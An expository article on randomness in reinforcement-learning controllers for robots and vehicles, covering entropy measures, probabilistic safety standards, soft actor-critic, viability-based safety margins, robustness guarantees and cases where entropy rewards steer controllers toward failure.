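# Randomness in the actions of autonomous controllers and what it means for safety

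## What it means for a controller to act at random, and what counts as safe

An autonomous controller is a program that turns a machine's sensor readings into commands, such as a steering angle for a car, joint positions for a walking robot, or a velocity for a drone. Engineers have long derived these programs from the physics of the machine, but increasingly they train them instead. A common training method is reinforcement learning, which improves a controller through trial and error, using a numerical reward to score its behavior. Controllers trained this way often draw each command at random from a probability distribution that depends on the situation, so the same car may steer slightly differently on two trips along the same stretch of road.

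Randomness in a controller's actions is sometimes harmful, but it can also be useful. Learning by trial and error requires some variation in actions, and a sudden increase in randomness may be a useful warning of trouble. Telling these cases apart requires some vocabulary from control theory, a way to measure randomness, and a definition of "safe", which is the hardest of the three to settle.

### The control loop

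Many times a second, a controller reads the state of the machine and its surroundings and issues a command, and then the state changes. Control engineers write each step as x_{k+1} = f(x_k, u_k, w_k), where x is the state, u the command, w a disturbance such as a gust of wind, and k the step number. *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (Schoellig, Müller and colleagues, 2026) uses both "feedback controller" and "policy" to mean the rule that maps the current state to a command.

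Reinforcement learning describes the same loop with probabilities and adds a reward, giving a model called a Markov decision process. *Entropy Regularization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Taricco, 2026) lists its parts: a set of states, a set of actions, transition probabilities P(s′|s, a) for the next state s′ given the current state s and action a, a reward r(s, a), a distribution over starting states, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1.

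For a car that has to keep to its lane at a steady speed, the state is its distance from the lane centre, its heading relative to the road and the curvature ahead, and the action is a steering angle. The transition probabilities account for the car's geometry, gusts and ruts, and the reward might be minus the squared distance from the centre. The discount factor γ multiplies a reward k steps ahead by γ^k, so with γ = 0.99 and ten decisions a second, a reward ten seconds ahead counts for about 37% of an immediate one. Training searches for the policy with the largest expected discounted sum of rewards, E[Σ γ^t r(s_t, a_t)]. Because this expectation averages over everything random, a policy that always drives slightly off centre can have the same score as one that drives perfectly on most days and ends up in a ditch on a few.

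Calling a process "Markov" assumes that its state contains all the information relevant to what happens next. Distance and heading are not enough for a car whose steering motor lags, because the last command is still taking effect. *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) addresses this problem by adding the missing variables to the state, such as velocity, actuator temperature or the previous command. Often no sensor can supply them. Murphy's *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) treats full observation of the state as a simplification of the general problem, in which the controller observes only part of the world. Given only what the controller observes, the effects of everything else appear random.

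A deterministic policy assigns one action to each state. A stochastic policy, written π(a|s), assigns a probability to every action in each state. For steering a car, the usual choice is a Gaussian, or bell curve. A neural network computes the mean angle μ, training also sets the standard deviation σ, and the controller draws the steering angle from this distribution. As σ shrinks to zero, the policy becomes deterministic, but the car can still follow a different path on each drive because of gusts of wind. Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, trained Gaussian policies for a humanoid robot that decides 50 times a second and a small drone that decides 100 times a second.

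### Putting a number on the spread

Entropy is the standard measure of how random a policy is in a given state. For a finite set of actions, it is H = −Σ p ln p, where p is the probability of each action. If a car steers left, straight or right with probability one third each, H = ln 3, or about 1.10. If it goes straight 98% of the time and left or right 1% of the time each, H is about 0.11. If it always takes the same action in that state, H is zero. Many training methods add a weighted entropy term to the reward so that the policy stays somewhat random.

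For a continuous action such as a steering angle, an integral replaces the sum, and the entropy of a Gaussian with standard deviation σ is ½ ln(2πeσ²). This value depends on the unit of measurement. A standard deviation of one degree gives an entropy of 1.42, but the same standard deviation in radians, 0.0175, gives −2.63. The entropy is negative whenever σ is below about 0.24 in the chosen unit, and, as *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out, it goes to minus infinity as the distribution narrows to a point. Zero entropy therefore does not mean "no randomness" here, and comparing the entropies of two robots with different command units is meaningless.

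According to *Where Entropy Is Measured Matters* (2026), rescaling the action by a fixed factor shifts the entropy by a constant and leaves every gradient, the direction in which training pushes the policy, unchanged. Training is therefore mostly unaffected, but an alarm that goes off above a certain entropy needs its threshold adjusted when the units change. Non-linear transformations cause more trouble. Many controllers draw from an unbounded Gaussian and then squash the result into the range the motor accepts. The squashing compresses the spread most near the ends of the range, so the entropy of the Gaussian and the entropy of the motor command can change differently.

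Total entropy can also be misleading for a machine with many joints. The entropy of a multivariate Gaussian depends on the determinant of its covariance matrix, and *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026) notes that this entropy diverges to minus infinity as the variance in any one direction approaches zero. One joint held almost rigid can therefore make the total entropy very low even when the other joints move widely at random.

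Entropy also doesn't describe the shape of the action distribution. Suppose an obstacle stands in the middle of a wide road and the policy swerves ten degrees left or right with equal probability, with a standard deviation of half a degree around each angle. The entropy is 1.42, the same as for a policy that drives straight with a standard deviation of one degree.

### Where the spread comes from

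Taricco warns that entropy can reflect useful exploration in one setting and only noise in another. For a controller on the road, a wide action distribution can have at least four causes.

One source of randomness is deliberate exploration. Bista (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning*, gives the usual reason, which is that an agent that always repeats the same action may never discover a better one. This randomness may remain after learning ends. A policy can also be random because several actions are equally good. The car facing an obstacle on a wide road can pass on either side, and a policy that gives each side half the probability does no worse than one that always picks the same side, provided the car then keeps to the side it selects.

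Chance and hidden facts are another source of randomness. A pedestrian at the kerb might step out, and a parked van might hide a child. If some human drivers braked in that situation and others did not, a controller that learned from them may reproduce the split in its distribution over actions. The last source is ignorance. A controller trained on dry roads has no basis for choosing any particular steering angle on snow. It still outputs a distribution, and whether that distribution is wide or narrow has to be tested by experiment.

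Statisticians call the last two aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. *JUCAL* (2026) describes aleatoric uncertainty, as in the pedestrian example, as randomness in the process that generates the data, which more data of the same kind will not reduce. Epistemic uncertainty, as in the snow example, is lack of knowledge about that process, and it should shrink as training data accumulate.

The line between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty is less firm than their names suggest. *JUCAL* itself acknowledges that measuring an additional feature can reduce aleatoric uncertainty. If the car has a sensor that can detect what is behind the van, what was treated as chance becomes something it can measure. *Machine Learning* (2025) finds the terms used inconsistently: one much-cited source first distinguishes randomness from ignorance, then uncertainty that more information can reduce from uncertainty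 it cannot, which is a different distinction. *Epistemic Deep Learning* (2025) cites recent work that questions whether the two kinds can be cleanly separated in large models at all.

Exploration and ties don't fit neatly into the division between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. Exploration noise is added by design, and both sides of the obstacle would remain equally good even with perfect sensors and unlimited data. *Stochastic Actor-Critic* (2026) counts the policy's own randomness as aleatoric, together with chance in the rewards and transitions. That makes sense for predicting future reward, which the controller's random choices also affect. It helps an engineer less in working out why the distribution is wide, because the causes call for different responses. Exploration noise can be removed once training ends, while a tie needs no remedy. The pedestrian is a reason to slow down,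 and the snow is a reason to collect more data or call a human.

### Three standards of safety

Safety in this literature starts from a set of permitted states. Brunke, Greeff and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Learning in Robotics*, use the driving lane as their example, and sort guarantees about staying inside such a set into three levels of strength. In slightly simplified form, the standards are these:

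- Never failing: the constraint holds at every step, without exception. Where the world itself is random, the nearest equivalent is that it holds "almost surely", with probability one.
- Failing with probability at most δ, for some small number δ chosen in advance. This is a chance constraint.
- Keeping the expected cost under a budget: E[Σ c(s_t, a_t)] ≤ d, where c charges for violations and d is the budget. A problem that maximizes reward under this condition is a constrained Markov decision process.

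Schoellig and colleagues explain that a state can satisfy every constraint and still make a later violation unavoidable. For example, a car travelling at 20 metres per second that can brake at 8 metres per second squared needs 25 metres to stop. If it is 20 metres behind a stationary lorry and has no room to swerve, it has not hit anything yet, but a crash is already certain. An action is viable if the controller can still avoid failure for ever after taking it. A controller that takes only viable actions meets the standard of never failing.

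A plain Gaussian policy cannot meet this standard on any road where some steering angle is not viable, because it gives every range of angles some probability, however tiny. To meet it, the designer must cut off the distribution's tails or add a filter that replaces bad commands before they reach the wheels.

The strictness of a chance constraint depends on the period its probability covers. Brunke and colleagues apply the probability to each time step, whereas Mestres and colleagues apply it to staying in the safe set for a whole episode. Their humanoid makes 500 decisions in a ten-second episode. If failures were independent, a 99.9% guarantee of safety at each step would still allow failure in 39% of episodes.

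The expected-cost budget is the most forgiving standard. *Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints* (Castellano, Min and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with a very small problem that has two actions. "Left" earns one unit of reward, does one unit of damage, and leaves the agent where it was. "Right" ends the episode. If the budget allows an expected damage of 5, the best policy whose choice depends only on the current state goes left with probability 5/6. Its average damage is exactly 5, so it meets the budget. But the damage is zero in one episode out of six, above 5 in about a third of them and above 10 in 13%, so the policy would fail a rule that damage must never exceed 5. The best policy under that rule goes left five times and then right. It is deterministic, and it needs memory to track the damage it has already done.

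The same gap exists for a car, where a policy can keep within a budget of 0.01 crashes per trip and still crash on one trip in a hundred. *SB-TRPO* (2025) therefore argues for a budget of zero in problems where failure must not happen. It observes that with non-negative costs a zero budget expresses "never" exactly, while any positive budget permits some violations and adds an arbitrary number that someone has to tune.

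A budget that limits the expected number of unsafe steps in an episode to δ also limits the probability of any unsafe step to δ. A chance constraint, which limits only that probability, does not imply the same budget. For example, a robot that falls in 1% of episodes and then lies on the floor for 500 steps has a 1% failure probability but an expected five unsafe steps. Mestres and colleagues prove a version of the first result that allows for discounting, but discounting weakens the guarantee. With γ = 0.99 over 500 steps, their formula guarantees only that the failure probability is at most about 30δ, because a fall late in the episode adds little to the discounted sum. The designer can restore the original guarantee by tightening the budget.

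Budgets have a practical use, even though the failure probability is what people care about. When Mestres and colleagues trained directly on the failure probability, learning tended to stall, possibly because a single pass-or-fail mark per episode carries so little information. They trained on a cumulative cost instead.

### A small probability, many times a second

Suppose the lane tolerates a steering error of up to three standard deviations. A Gaussian draw falls outside that margin with probability p = 0.27%. The probability of at least one such draw in n independent attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^n. A controller that draws ten times a second makes 600 attempts in a minute, so the probability that it exceeds the margin at least once in that minute is about 80%. The table repeats the calculation for wider margins.

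| Margin, in standard deviations | Per draw | Within a minute | Within an hour | Within 1,000 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.27% | 80% | nearly 100% | nearly 100% |
| 4 | 0.006% | 4% | 90% | nearly 100% |
| 5 | 0.00006% | 0.03% | 2% | nearly 100% |
| 6 | 0.0000002% | 0.0001% | 0.007% | 7% |

Engineers usually distrust probabilities this far out in the tail, because errors in nature tend to have fatter tails than a Gaussian. Here the software draws from a Gaussian, so the tail is as thin as the Gaussian formula gives. The weak point is the margin, which may be five standard deviations on a dry, straight road but only two on an icy bend.

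Stochastic controllers work, even though the table, taken at face value, would rule them all out. The drone that Mestres and colleagues trained makes 1,000 decisions in a ten-second episode. For any one component of its command, at least one draw falls more than three standard deviations from the mean in 93% of episodes. The policy still kept its rate of safety violations low throughout training in simulation.

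The main reason is inertia. Suppose a car with a wheelbase of 2.7 metres is travelling at 20 metres a second with its front wheels one degree off. If the error lasts a tenth of a second, the car moves sideways by 1.3 centimetres and ends up pointing about 0.7 degrees wrong, which the next few commands can correct. If it lasts a full second, ten times as long, the car moves sideways a hundred times as far, 1.3 metres, and is probably out of its lane. Safety therefore depends on the average error over a second or so, and independent errors largely cancel in an average. If the controller makes an independent error with standard deviation σ every tenth of a second, the mean of ten such errors has a standard deviation of σ/√10, about a third of σ. An average error of three σ over a second is then a 9.5-standard-deviation event, which for practical purposes does not happen.

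This protection depends on the draws being independent. If all ten draws in one second are the same, because the noise drifts slowly or the controller holds each draw, their average varies as much as a single draw.

Correlated noise still causes larger deviations when the controller corrects its steering. In a simple model, the controller removes a tenth of the car's deviation e_k at each step while noise w_k of standard deviation σ is added, so e_{k+1} = 0.9 e_k + w_k. With independent noise, the deviation settles at a standard deviation of about 2.3σ. If each noise value has a correlation of 0.9 with the one before, the figure is about 7.1σ, or about three times as much. The noise has the same distribution at any single instant in both cases, so policy entropy, which describes one instant, is also the same.

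Control theory has general results for the independent case. Schoellig and colleagues present one for independent disturbances with zero mean and finite variance. If some energy-like function of the state falls on average at each step, apart from a constant contributed by the noise, then the mean squared deviation stays bounded and the long-run average cost stays below that constant. Both bounds apply to averages, so rare large excursions remain possible. The guarantee is therefore closer to the expected-cost budget than to never failing.

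Averaging over repeated draws doesn't make some decisions safer. A car pulls out into a gap in traffic on a single draw, and later draws can't undo it. The same is true in any state close to the point where failure becomes unavoidable. When the car has an obstacle directly ahead, averaging is dangerous, because if it redraws left or right ten times a second, the swerves cancel and it drives straight on. To avoid the obstacle safely, it has to draw once and keep to that direction, whereas lane keeping requires it to keep redrawing.

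A wide action distribution can therefore push a machine out of its safe set. It can also reflect a hazard that was already there, such as a hidden pedestrian or an unfamiliar surface, or it can be harmless jitter that the vehicle's mass absorbs. Which of these applies depends on the controller and the situation.

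## How rewarding randomness can keep a controller away from danger

Ordinary reinforcement learning does not reward a controller for staying random once it has found the best action. Entropy-regularized reinforcement learning does, by adding a reward at every step for the entropy of the controller's action distribution. Engineers usually add this reward to help the controller explore during training, but it also affects how the trained controller behaves. Fewer actions are safe near a hazard, so a safe controller must act less randomly there and receives less entropy reward. Training therefore steers it towards places where it can safely vary its actions more.

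### The entropy-regularized objective

Training looks for the policy that maximizes

E[Σ γ^t (r(s_t, a_t) + α H(π(·|s_t)))],

where H is the policy entropy and α, the temperature, is the price of one unit of entropy in units of reward. Setting α to zero gives back the ordinary objective. The paper that introduced the best-known algorithm of this kind, *Soft Actor-Critic* (2018), points out that dividing the reward by α has the same effect as setting a temperature. A temperature of 0.2 can therefore be high for one reward function and low for another.

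The value of an action now has to include the entropy that the controller can expect to earn later. The soft Q-value of an action is its immediate reward plus the discounted value of the next state, Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ E[V(s′)]. The soft value V(s) is the policy's average Q-value in that state plus α times its entropy there. For a finite set of actions, the best policy is a softmax of the Q-values:

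π(a|s) = exp(Q(s, a)/α) / Σ_b exp(Q(s, b)/α),

and the value it achieves is V(s) = α ln Σ_b exp(Q(s, b)/α).

Suppose two actions have soft Q-values of 10 and 9. The policy takes the better one more than 99.99% of the time at a temperature of 0.1, 73% at 1, and 52% at 10. At any temperature above zero, every action has a nonzero probability.

Under the value formula, a state is also worth more when it offers more good actions. If n actions are equally good, each with soft Q-value Q, then V = Q + α ln n. A state with four such actions is worth 1.39α more than a state with one, and losing one of the four lowers its value by 0.29α, even though the controller can take only one action at a time.

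Soft actor-critic (SAC) approximates this solution with neural networks. *Soft Actor-Critic Algorithms and Applications* (Haarnoja, Zhou and colleagues, 2018) describes a version in which a "critic" network learns the soft Q-values from stored experience. Training pulls each estimate towards the observed reward plus the discounted soft value of the next state. The algorithm trains two critics and uses the lower estimate, because errors otherwise tend to inflate the values. An "actor" network outputs the mean and spread of a Gaussian, and training moves this Gaussian as close as it can to the softmax of the critic's values.

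SAC can also adjust its temperature α automatically. The user chooses a target average entropy, and the algorithm lowers α when the policy is more random than the target and raises it when the policy is less random. *Flexible Empowerment at Reasoning with Extended Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) still uses SAC as its baseline and notes that, with automatic tuning, SAC serves mainly to solve the task and only secondarily to explore.

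An early hint that the entropy reward makes controllers more robust came from Minitaur, a small four-legged robot. Haarnoja and colleagues trained it on flat ground for about two hours. It then walked up and down a slope, pushed through a pile of wooden blocks and stepped down stairs, none of which it had encountered in training. They credit the entropy reward, but this is a guess, because they report no comparison with a robot trained without it.

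### A fenced cliff

*Viability of Future Actions* (Massiani, von Rohr and colleagues, 2025) explains the effect without relying on exploration. An action is viable if failure can still be avoided after taking it. The viability kernel is the set of states with at least one viable action, so a car that is already too close to a lorry to stop is outside it. A safe policy takes only viable actions, so its entropy in any state is at most the logarithm of the number of viable actions there.

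The main example is a small grid. The agent starts in the bottom left corner, the targets fill the right-hand column, and three squares in the middle of the bottom row are a cliff. The agent can move up, down, left or right, and it loses one unit of reward per move until it reaches a target. In the fenced version, the agent can't move over the edge, so it has only three moves beside the cliff. Its entropy there is at most ln 3 (about 1.10), compared with ln 4 (about 1.39) where all four moves are available.

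The agent's best policy keeps away from the fence, even though nothing on this grid can hurt the agent. A square beside the fence gives up to 0.29α less entropy reward per step, which lowers its soft value. The softmax in neighbouring squares therefore makes moves into that square less likely. This reduces the entropy in those neighbouring squares, so their value falls too, and the effect spreads outwards, weakening with distance. The policy doesn't rule out moves towards the fence, because that would also reduce entropy.

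The temperature sets how much reward the policy gives up for room. Suppose a junction leads to two squares, one with three viable moves and one with four, all equally good. With γ = 0.95, the softmax picks the roomier square 57% of the time at any temperature. If stepping to the narrower square earns one extra unit of reward, the roomier square's share becomes 33% at a temperature of 1, 51% at 4 and 54% at 8. It becomes the more likely choice at a temperature of about 3.7. The difference in room shifts the odds only slightly at one junction, but on the grid the policy loses room at every step beside the fence.

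Massiani and colleagues solved the fenced grid at temperatures of 1, 4 and 8, and the most likely path ran further from the cliff as the temperature rose. They also solved it without any task reward. From the left of the grid, that policy's most likely moves lead to the top left corner and never cross to the targets. The agent could choose among all four moves forever at the targets, but discounting makes that later entropy worth less than the entropy it would lose on the way there.

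For a steering angle, the width of the viable range replaces the number of moves. The entropy of a uniform distribution over a range is the logarithm of the range's width. A hazard that rules out half the range therefore lowers the entropy by ln 2, or about 0.69, whether the designer measures in degrees or radians.

Massiani and colleagues show why a seemingly simpler method, rewarding the controller for the number of viable actions in each state it visits, can go wrong. A state may have many viable actions, most of which lead to states with hardly any options left. A policy could pass through that state and collect the reward for all of its actions, yet always take the one action that keeps more options open. Policy entropy counts only actions that the policy takes with some probability, so it also reflects where those actions lead.

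The proof covers only part of this argument. It shows that the total discounted entropy of the best safe policy never falls as the temperature rises, but not that a policy with more entropy withstands disturbances better. The case for that step is informal: if the most likely path runs through states where few actions are fatal, a random disturbance is less likely to produce a fatal action. The paper leaves a formal version to future work and relies on experiments.

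### The older cliff-walking result

Teachers have long used cliff walking, a textbook problem, to contrast two learning algorithms, Q-learning and SARSA. *Taming the Noise in Reinforcement Learning via Soft Updates* (Fox, Pakman and Tishby, 2015) uses a version in which the agent receives a penalty of 1 for each step and 5 for walking off the cliff, which also sends it back to the start. The agent explores by making a random move 10% of the time.

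Q-learning estimates the value of the best possible behaviour, ignoring the agent's random moves. When the agent has to walk past a cliff, Q-learning therefore learns the shortest route, along the edge, which would be best if the agent never moved at random. If a tenth of its moves are random and one in four of those goes over the edge, the agent has a 2.5% chance of falling at every step beside the cliff. SARSA estimates the value of the agent's own behaviour, including random moves, so it gives squares beside the edge a lower value and learns a route further inland. Fox and colleagues used a variant called Expected-SARSA, which quickly learned to avoid the cliff.

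SARSA and the entropy reward both produce a safety margin, but for different reasons. SARSA's margin comes from the falls that its own exploration would cause, so it disappears if exploration shrinks to zero. On the fenced grid, where no move leads to a fall, the entropy reward still produces a margin, but nothing would cause SARSA to form one.

G-learning, the algorithm that Fox and colleagues proposed, also penalizes deterministic policies, and it kept away from the cliff even better than Expected-SARSA. Near the edge, a good policy has to rule out downward moves, and doing so incurs the penalty. But G-learning reduces this penalty as it gathers data and gradually turns into Q-learning, whose best route runs along the edge, so the margin that protects the agent during learning fades. Massiani and colleagues accordingly advise against the common practice of lowering the temperature over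 training if the finished controller has to withstand disturbances.

### Replacing the fence with a penalty

In practice, nothing blocks a controller from taking a fatal action, meaning one that leaves the viability kernel. A learning controller also doesn't know in advance which actions are fatal. Designers usually subtract a penalty from the reward when the machine fails. Without an entropy reward, a large enough finite penalty leads to exactly the same best policies as blocking fatal actions would. With an entropy reward, no finite penalty does, because the softmax gives every action some probability. Sampling from the policy is therefore never perfectly safe in a state that has a fatal action.

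Massiani and colleagues prove that a penalty can come as close as the designer likes. For any δ above zero there is a penalty beyond which the best policy gives each fatal action a probability of at most δ. The proof compares two values. A viable action has a soft Q-value of at least some constant v, because a deterministic safe policy could follow it. A fatal action has a value of at most u₁ + αu₂ − pu₃, where u₁ bounds the reward still to come, αu₂ bounds the entropy reward, and u₃ discounts the penalty for any delay before the failure happens. The softmax turns the gap between these values into a ratio of probabilities, and it follows that each fatal action stays below δ if

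p > (u₁ − v)/u₃ + α(u₂ + ln(1/δ))/u₃.

This sufficient penalty grows in proportion to the temperature. Making fatal actions a thousand times rarer adds only 6.9α/u₃ to it. The penalty must also be larger the longer the crash is delayed after the fatal action. With γ = 0.95 and a delay of 50 steps, u₃ is about 0.08 and the penalty has to be 13 times as large as for an immediate crash. Applying the penalty earlier, once failure has become unavoidable, reduces this problem, but the designer then has to know when that is.

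The limit δ applies to each fatal action at each step, so the risk still builds up over many decisions. If the car makes ten decisions a second and each state has one fatal action, δ = 0.001 allows up to a 45% chance that the car takes a fatal action within a minute.

The policy's mode, its most probable action, is much safer than an action sampled from the policy. With four actions, the mode has a probability of at least 1/4, so it cannot be fatal once every fatal action has a probability below 1/4. A finite penalty is therefore enough to make the mode perfectly safe, even though sampling might still send the controller off the cliff one time in five. The proofs assume a finite number of states, deterministic transitions and an exactly optimized policy, none of which holds for a neural network driving a car.

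A high enough temperature α overcomes any fixed penalty for falling. In the unfenced grid, an agent that falls stays in the cliff square, where all four moves do nothing, and keeps collecting the full ln 4 of entropy at every step. With γ = 0.95, this entropy is worth about 28α in total, but the agent receives the penalty only once, so raising the temperature without raising the penalty makes falling more attractive.

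In most robotics benchmarks, failure ends the episode, so a controller that fails loses its future entropy reward. If the entropy is positive, this loss acts as an extra penalty for failure that grows with the temperature. With continuous actions, the entropy can be negative, and ending the episode then lets the controller avoid further penalties, which is one way an entropy reward can encourage failure.

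### Tests on a pendulum and a hopper

Massiani and colleagues trained SAC on two simulated machines to test whether the margin helps against disturbances. They did 25 training runs at each of ten fixed temperatures from 0.1 to 1.0, without adding outside noise. In the tests, they executed each policy's mode and added a new random error between −ε and ε to every command. Each trained policy ran for 100 episodes, and an episode counted as a success if the machine never failed.

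The first machine is a pendulum that starts upright. The reward encourages a lean of 40 degrees, which is more than the pendulum's weak motor can hold. Leaning beyond 90 degrees counts as failure and carries a penalty of 90. The best ordinary policy leans the pendulum as far as it safely can. The second machine is a one-legged robot that earns reward for hopping forward and fails if it leaves a range of healthy postures. Its failure penalty is 500 in the paper's text but 300 in the table of settings.

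The table shows average success rates at four of the temperatures. The pendulum's motor accepts commands from −2 to 2, so an error of 1.6 is 80% of its full torque. The hopper's motors accept commands from −1 to 1.

| Temperature | Pendulum, ε = 1.0 | Pendulum, ε = 1.6 | Hopper, no noise | Hopper, ε = 0.5 | Hopper, ε = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 16% | 0% | 93% | 31% | 5% |
| 0.4 | 100% | 76% | 96% | 67% | 27% |
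| 0.8 | 100% | 98% | 100% | 92% | 58% |
| 1.0 | 100% | 92% | 89% | 83% | 60% |

Higher temperatures clearly help with the pendulum. The policy holds it closer to upright, where it has more torque to spare, and withstands much larger errors. The hopper improves less steadily. With an error of 0.5, it succeeds less often at a temperature of 0.5 than at 0.4 (54% against 67%), and at a temperature of 1.0 it fails in 11% of episodes even without noise. Training runs at the same temperature also differ widely, with standard deviations of up to about 45 percentage points.

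Both machines earn less reward as they become more robust. The pendulum stays further from its target, and the hopper moves more slowly. In some high-temperature runs the hopper just stands still and collects the reward for staying healthy. These runs can count as successes in the table because success only means not failing, so some of the hopper's apparent gain comes from standing still instead of hopping.

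The experiment also doesn't fully establish what causes the margin. SAC samples its actions during training, and a Gaussian policy can't exclude only the fatal ones. The critic's value estimates therefore also account for failures that the policy's own randomness would cause, much as SARSA's do. Only the fenced grid isolates the value of keeping options open. The test errors were independent from one step to the next, and inertia averages out that kind of noise best, so a steady push or a slow drift could give worse results. Because the temperatures were fixed, the figures don't carry over directly to SAC with automatic tuning, where the final temperature depends on the entropy target.

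### Robust return is a different guarantee

Eysenbach and Levine (2021) had already proved robustness results in *Maximum Entropy RL (Provably) Solves Some Robust RL Problems*, but theirs concern the return, the total reward of an episode. They studied how much return a policy keeps if an adversary makes any of a permitted set of changes to the reward function or the dynamics after training.

For rewards, they show that with α = 1 the entropy-regularized return of a policy equals its lowest ordinary return over a certain set of reward functions. An adversary that sees the policy and then picks from this set does best with r(s, a) − ln π(a|s). This function adds a large bonus to actions the policy rarely takes and a small one to its favourites, so a predictable policy gains least from it. The earlier *If MaxEnt RL is the Answer, What is the Question?* (Eysenbach and Levine, 2019) describes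 the same idea as a two-player game. It also observes that many researchers train a stochastic policy and then evaluate a deterministic version of it, to which this guarantee does not apply.

The result for dynamics needs a positive reward and a different training signal. In place of r, the controller has to train on a pessimistic reward r̄ = (1/T) ln r + H[s′|s, a], where T is the length of the episode and the last term is the entropy of the next state. The theorem then bounds the return under changed transition probabilities p̃:

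min J(π; p̃, r) ≥ exp(J(π; p, r̄) + ln T),

where J is the entropy-regularized return and p the original dynamics. The minimum covers every p̃ whose distance from p, averaged over the policy's trajectories, is at most a budget ε. The distance is large when p̃ makes a normally common transition very unlikely. The adversary can spend its budget on big changes in a few states or small changes in many.

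The inequality needs a correction as printed. In a one-step episode with four actions, a reward of 1 for each and only one possible next state, the uniform policy has an entropy-regularized return of 1 + ln 4, about 2.39, but the right-hand side is 4. The proof loses a constant when it replaces the limit on the adversary with a penalty term. Subtracting ε inside the exponential corrects the inequality and preserves the main conclusion that entropy-regularized training on r̄ raises a lower bound on the worst-case return. However, each extra unit of budget then divides the guaranteed return by e, so the guarantee is weaker when it covers larger changes.

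The budget ε is at least T times the average policy entropy, so a policy with an average entropy of 1 over 100 steps has a budget of at least 100. Raising the temperature increases the budget, but Eysenbach and Levine show in an appendix that it also shrinks the set of reward functions covered around a given one.

A budget of 100 is hard to interpret for a physical machine. Eysenbach and Levine work through a case in which the next state is a linear function of the current state and action plus Gaussian noise. The adversary raises the standard deviation of the noise from 1 to √2 and shifts the next state by β. The set includes this change if β²/2 plus about 5.6 is no more than the budget. By their calculation, the distance becomes infinite if the adversary shifts the state without adding noise. The guarantee would then not cover a steady crosswind that pushes a car sideways without making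 its motion more erratic.

The experiments, all in simulation, go beyond what the theorem covers. In one, a robot arm learned to push a puck to a goal and then faced a barrier that was absent in training. The policy trained with ordinary reinforcement learning had learned a single route and almost always hit the barrier, while the entropy-regularized policy used many routes and often got around it. In another, the arm had to insert a peg into a hole, and an optimizer searched for the worst place to move the hole. Only the entropy-regularized policy succeeded when the hole moved by 1.5 or 2 centimetres, and both policies failed at larger distances.

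Rewarding a policy for randomness has a different effect from adding random errors to an ordinary policy. In a navigation task with costly regions near the start, the entropy-regularized policy acted almost deterministically while passing them and became more random afterwards. It often got round a new obstacle later on the route. An ordinary policy with constant Gaussian noise could also get round the obstacle, but not without straying into the costly regions on the way.

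None of this guarantees that a safety constraint holds. Suppose the puck is a delivery robot, the barrier is a parked car, and the policy finds a way round in seven attempts out of ten. Its average return is far better than a policy that always hits the car would get, but it still collides in 30% of episodes. Spreading probability over many routes keeps the average return up because some routes remain open. The margin that Massiani and colleagues describe comes instead from where the most likely route runs, and it can keep a machine out of the failure set even when the machine takes the same route every time.

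## How rewarding randomness can steer a controller into failure

The entropy reward draws a controller towards situations that leave it many acceptable actions. Near a cliff this protects the controller, because it has more room to move further inland. But a controller that has already failed may also have many acceptable actions, since nothing it does makes the outcome better or worse. Zhang, Chang and Gao (2025) show in *When Maximum Entropy Misleads Policy Optimization* that an entropy-regularized controller can then prefer failure to success.

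### A good state with little room

Their toy problem involves two decisions, and each action is a number between −1 and 1. At the start, a negative number leads to a "good" state and any other number leads to a "bad" one. In the good state, actions between −0.1 and 0.1, a tenth of the range, earn a reward of 1, and all others earn −20. In the bad state, every action earns −1. The best plan is to enter the good state and then choose a number close to zero.

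For a continuous action, the soft value of a state is V = α ln ∫ exp(Q(a)/α) da. At a temperature of 1, ignoring discounting, the two states are worth:

- good: ln(0.2e¹ + 1.8e⁻²⁰) ≈ 1 + ln 0.2 ≈ −0.61
- bad: ln(2e⁻¹) = −1 + ln 2 ≈ −0.31

The bad state scores higher than the good state because staying inside the narrow strip in the good state means giving up entropy. The risk of missing the strip has almost no effect on the result. The best entropy-regularized policy in the good state misses about once in 150 million attempts, so raising the penalty for a miss from 20 to 2,000 would change nothing.

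At a temperature of α, the good state is worth 1 + α ln 0.2 and the bad state is worth −1 + α ln 2. These are equal at α = 2/ln 10, or about 0.87, and the good state is worth more at lower temperatures. At a temperature of 0.2, the good state is worth 0.68 and the bad state −0.86.

Even at a temperature of 1, the exact softmax policy would choose the bad state only 57% of the time. Zhang and colleagues report that SAC did worse, with almost every run ending badly. Its Gaussian has a single peak, which settled in the middle of the bad half.

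The Gaussian also lowers the soft value of the good state. It has to be much narrower than the strip to keep its tails out of the penalty zone, and the trained policy had a standard deviation of only 0.027 there. Zhang and colleagues report soft values of about −1.7 for the good state and −0.5 for the bad one. The standard entropy formula, applied to their fitted spreads, gives about −1.2 and −0.3. With the formula's values, the temperature has to fall to about 0.7 before the good state has the higher soft value.

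Zhang and colleagues also trained a controller with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a common algorithm that mainly maximizes the task reward. They used no entropy bonus, and the controller learned to enter the good state.

### Adding the trap to any problem

A construction called the entropy bifurcation extension builds the same trap into any control problem with continuous actions. Suppose a car at a junction can take a safe road or a dangerous one. The extension puts a gate in front of each road. At a gate, actions in one interval let the car through, and actions in another lead to a dead end where the episode stops. Passing through earns just enough reward to offset the discounting of the extra step. An ordinary controller always passes through, so each gate is worth exactly as much to it as the road behind it.

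The soft value of a gate is different:

V = α ln(w₁ exp(Q₁/α) + w₂ exp(Q₂/α)),

where w₁ and Q₁ are the width and value of the interval that leads through, and w₂ and Q₂ those of the dead end. If the dead end is bad enough, the second term vanishes and the gate is worth Q₁ + α ln w₁. A passage of width 0.001 in front of the safe road lowers its value by 6.9α, and one of width 10 in front of the dangerous road raises that road's value by 2.3α. By choosing the widths and the dead ends' rewards, a designer can give the gates any soft values at all, and the softmax at the junction then follows those values. The rest of the problem stays as it was.

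Zhang and colleagues prove that a designer who does this at every state can make the best entropy-regularized policy perform as badly as the worst policy in the original problem. The best ordinary policy still earns what it did before. (Strictly, the softmax gives every action some probability, so the designer can come as close as they like to the worst policy without quite reaching it.)

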